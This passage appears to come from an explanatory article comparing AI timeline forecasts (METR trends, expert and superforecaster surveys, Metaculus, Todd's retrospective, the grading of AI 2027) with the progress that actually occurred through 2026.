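Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the charts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. Real research tasks are messier than test tasks, which designers choose partly because a computer can mark them. Naam finds that the length of task AI could handle 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the AI Futures scenario implied. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which hasn't published anything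 as detailed. So he and METR could both be right about different companies, though it would be odd if two close rivals differed that much.

Mowshowitz thinks the group is right to move its dates closer but has moved them too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also complains that anyone who had taken the companies' earlier statements seriously should have moved their dates months ago.

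### Panels, surveys and a prediction site

Larger groups of forecasters give much later dates, although they are mostly forecasting something else.

| Forecast | Target | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
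| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI makes human AI researchers unnecessary | 2027 |

Lee gives the definition that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel used. The panel's experts gave a median year of 2050, which is also conditional, because it assumes that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80% chance of that agreement. An expert who held both medians would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and would put the unconditional 50% point some years later. The superforecasters' conditional median was slightly earlier, at 2047.

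Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, AI Impacts' respondents moved their date for all tasks from 2047 to 2042. Their date is eight years earlier than the institute's, even though their target is stricter because it includes physical work and requires AI to be cheaper than people. Different definitions therefore can't fully explain the gap. The institute's panel had also seen well over a year more progress. The panel may have been more careful, or AI researchers may be more optimistic about their own field.

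On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the date for "weakly general AI" moved from around 2026 in early 2024 to August 2028 in July 2026, while almost everyone else's forecasts moved earlier. The question requires one system to pass a particular kind of Turing test, do well on a set of ambiguous sentences and on the math section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. Companies have little reason to build a single system that does all of this, however capable their models are, so the later date may reflect the wording of the question more than a loss of confidence in AI. The site's users expect a more demanding "general AI system", which also has to assemble a model car, in October 2032.

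### Too slow on tests, too fast on the scenario

Benjamin Todd, who wrote an influential case for short timelines in March 2025, has since compared his own and others' forecasts with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies generally overestimated it, by a modest amount.

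| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

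Todd forecast higher scores on the two tests than most people did, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. Part of his explanation is that people easily assume scores will rise by the same amount each year. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year and the odds of solving a problem keep doubling annually, it reaches 40% four years later, whereas adding two points a year gives only 12%. He also hadn't known whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and had often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

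That second mistake means the misses are not independent. Most of them come from one wrong guess about whether a trend would continue, so a dozen forecasts that were too low may tell us little more than two or three would. Assuming that the steeper trend will continue can go just as badly, as it did with OpenAI's compute trend.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2054. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved one. Mathematicians may take years to confirm it, but Todd thinks the hundreds of other results that followed make the forecast look wrong in any case. He had given such an event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

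*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, is the main example of a forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75% as more data came in, and Todd cites 70–90%.

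*AI 2027* depicts the timeline that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) thought most likely. They explain in a later note that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. Progress was therefore more likely than not to be slower than in the scenario, and 75% of its pace is a respectable result.

On some measures, the scenario was too slow. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. And if METR's estimate is right, AI was speeding up research in November by as much as the scenario predicted for five months later.

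Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected little visible effect on output or total employment by now, and little effect has been visible so far.
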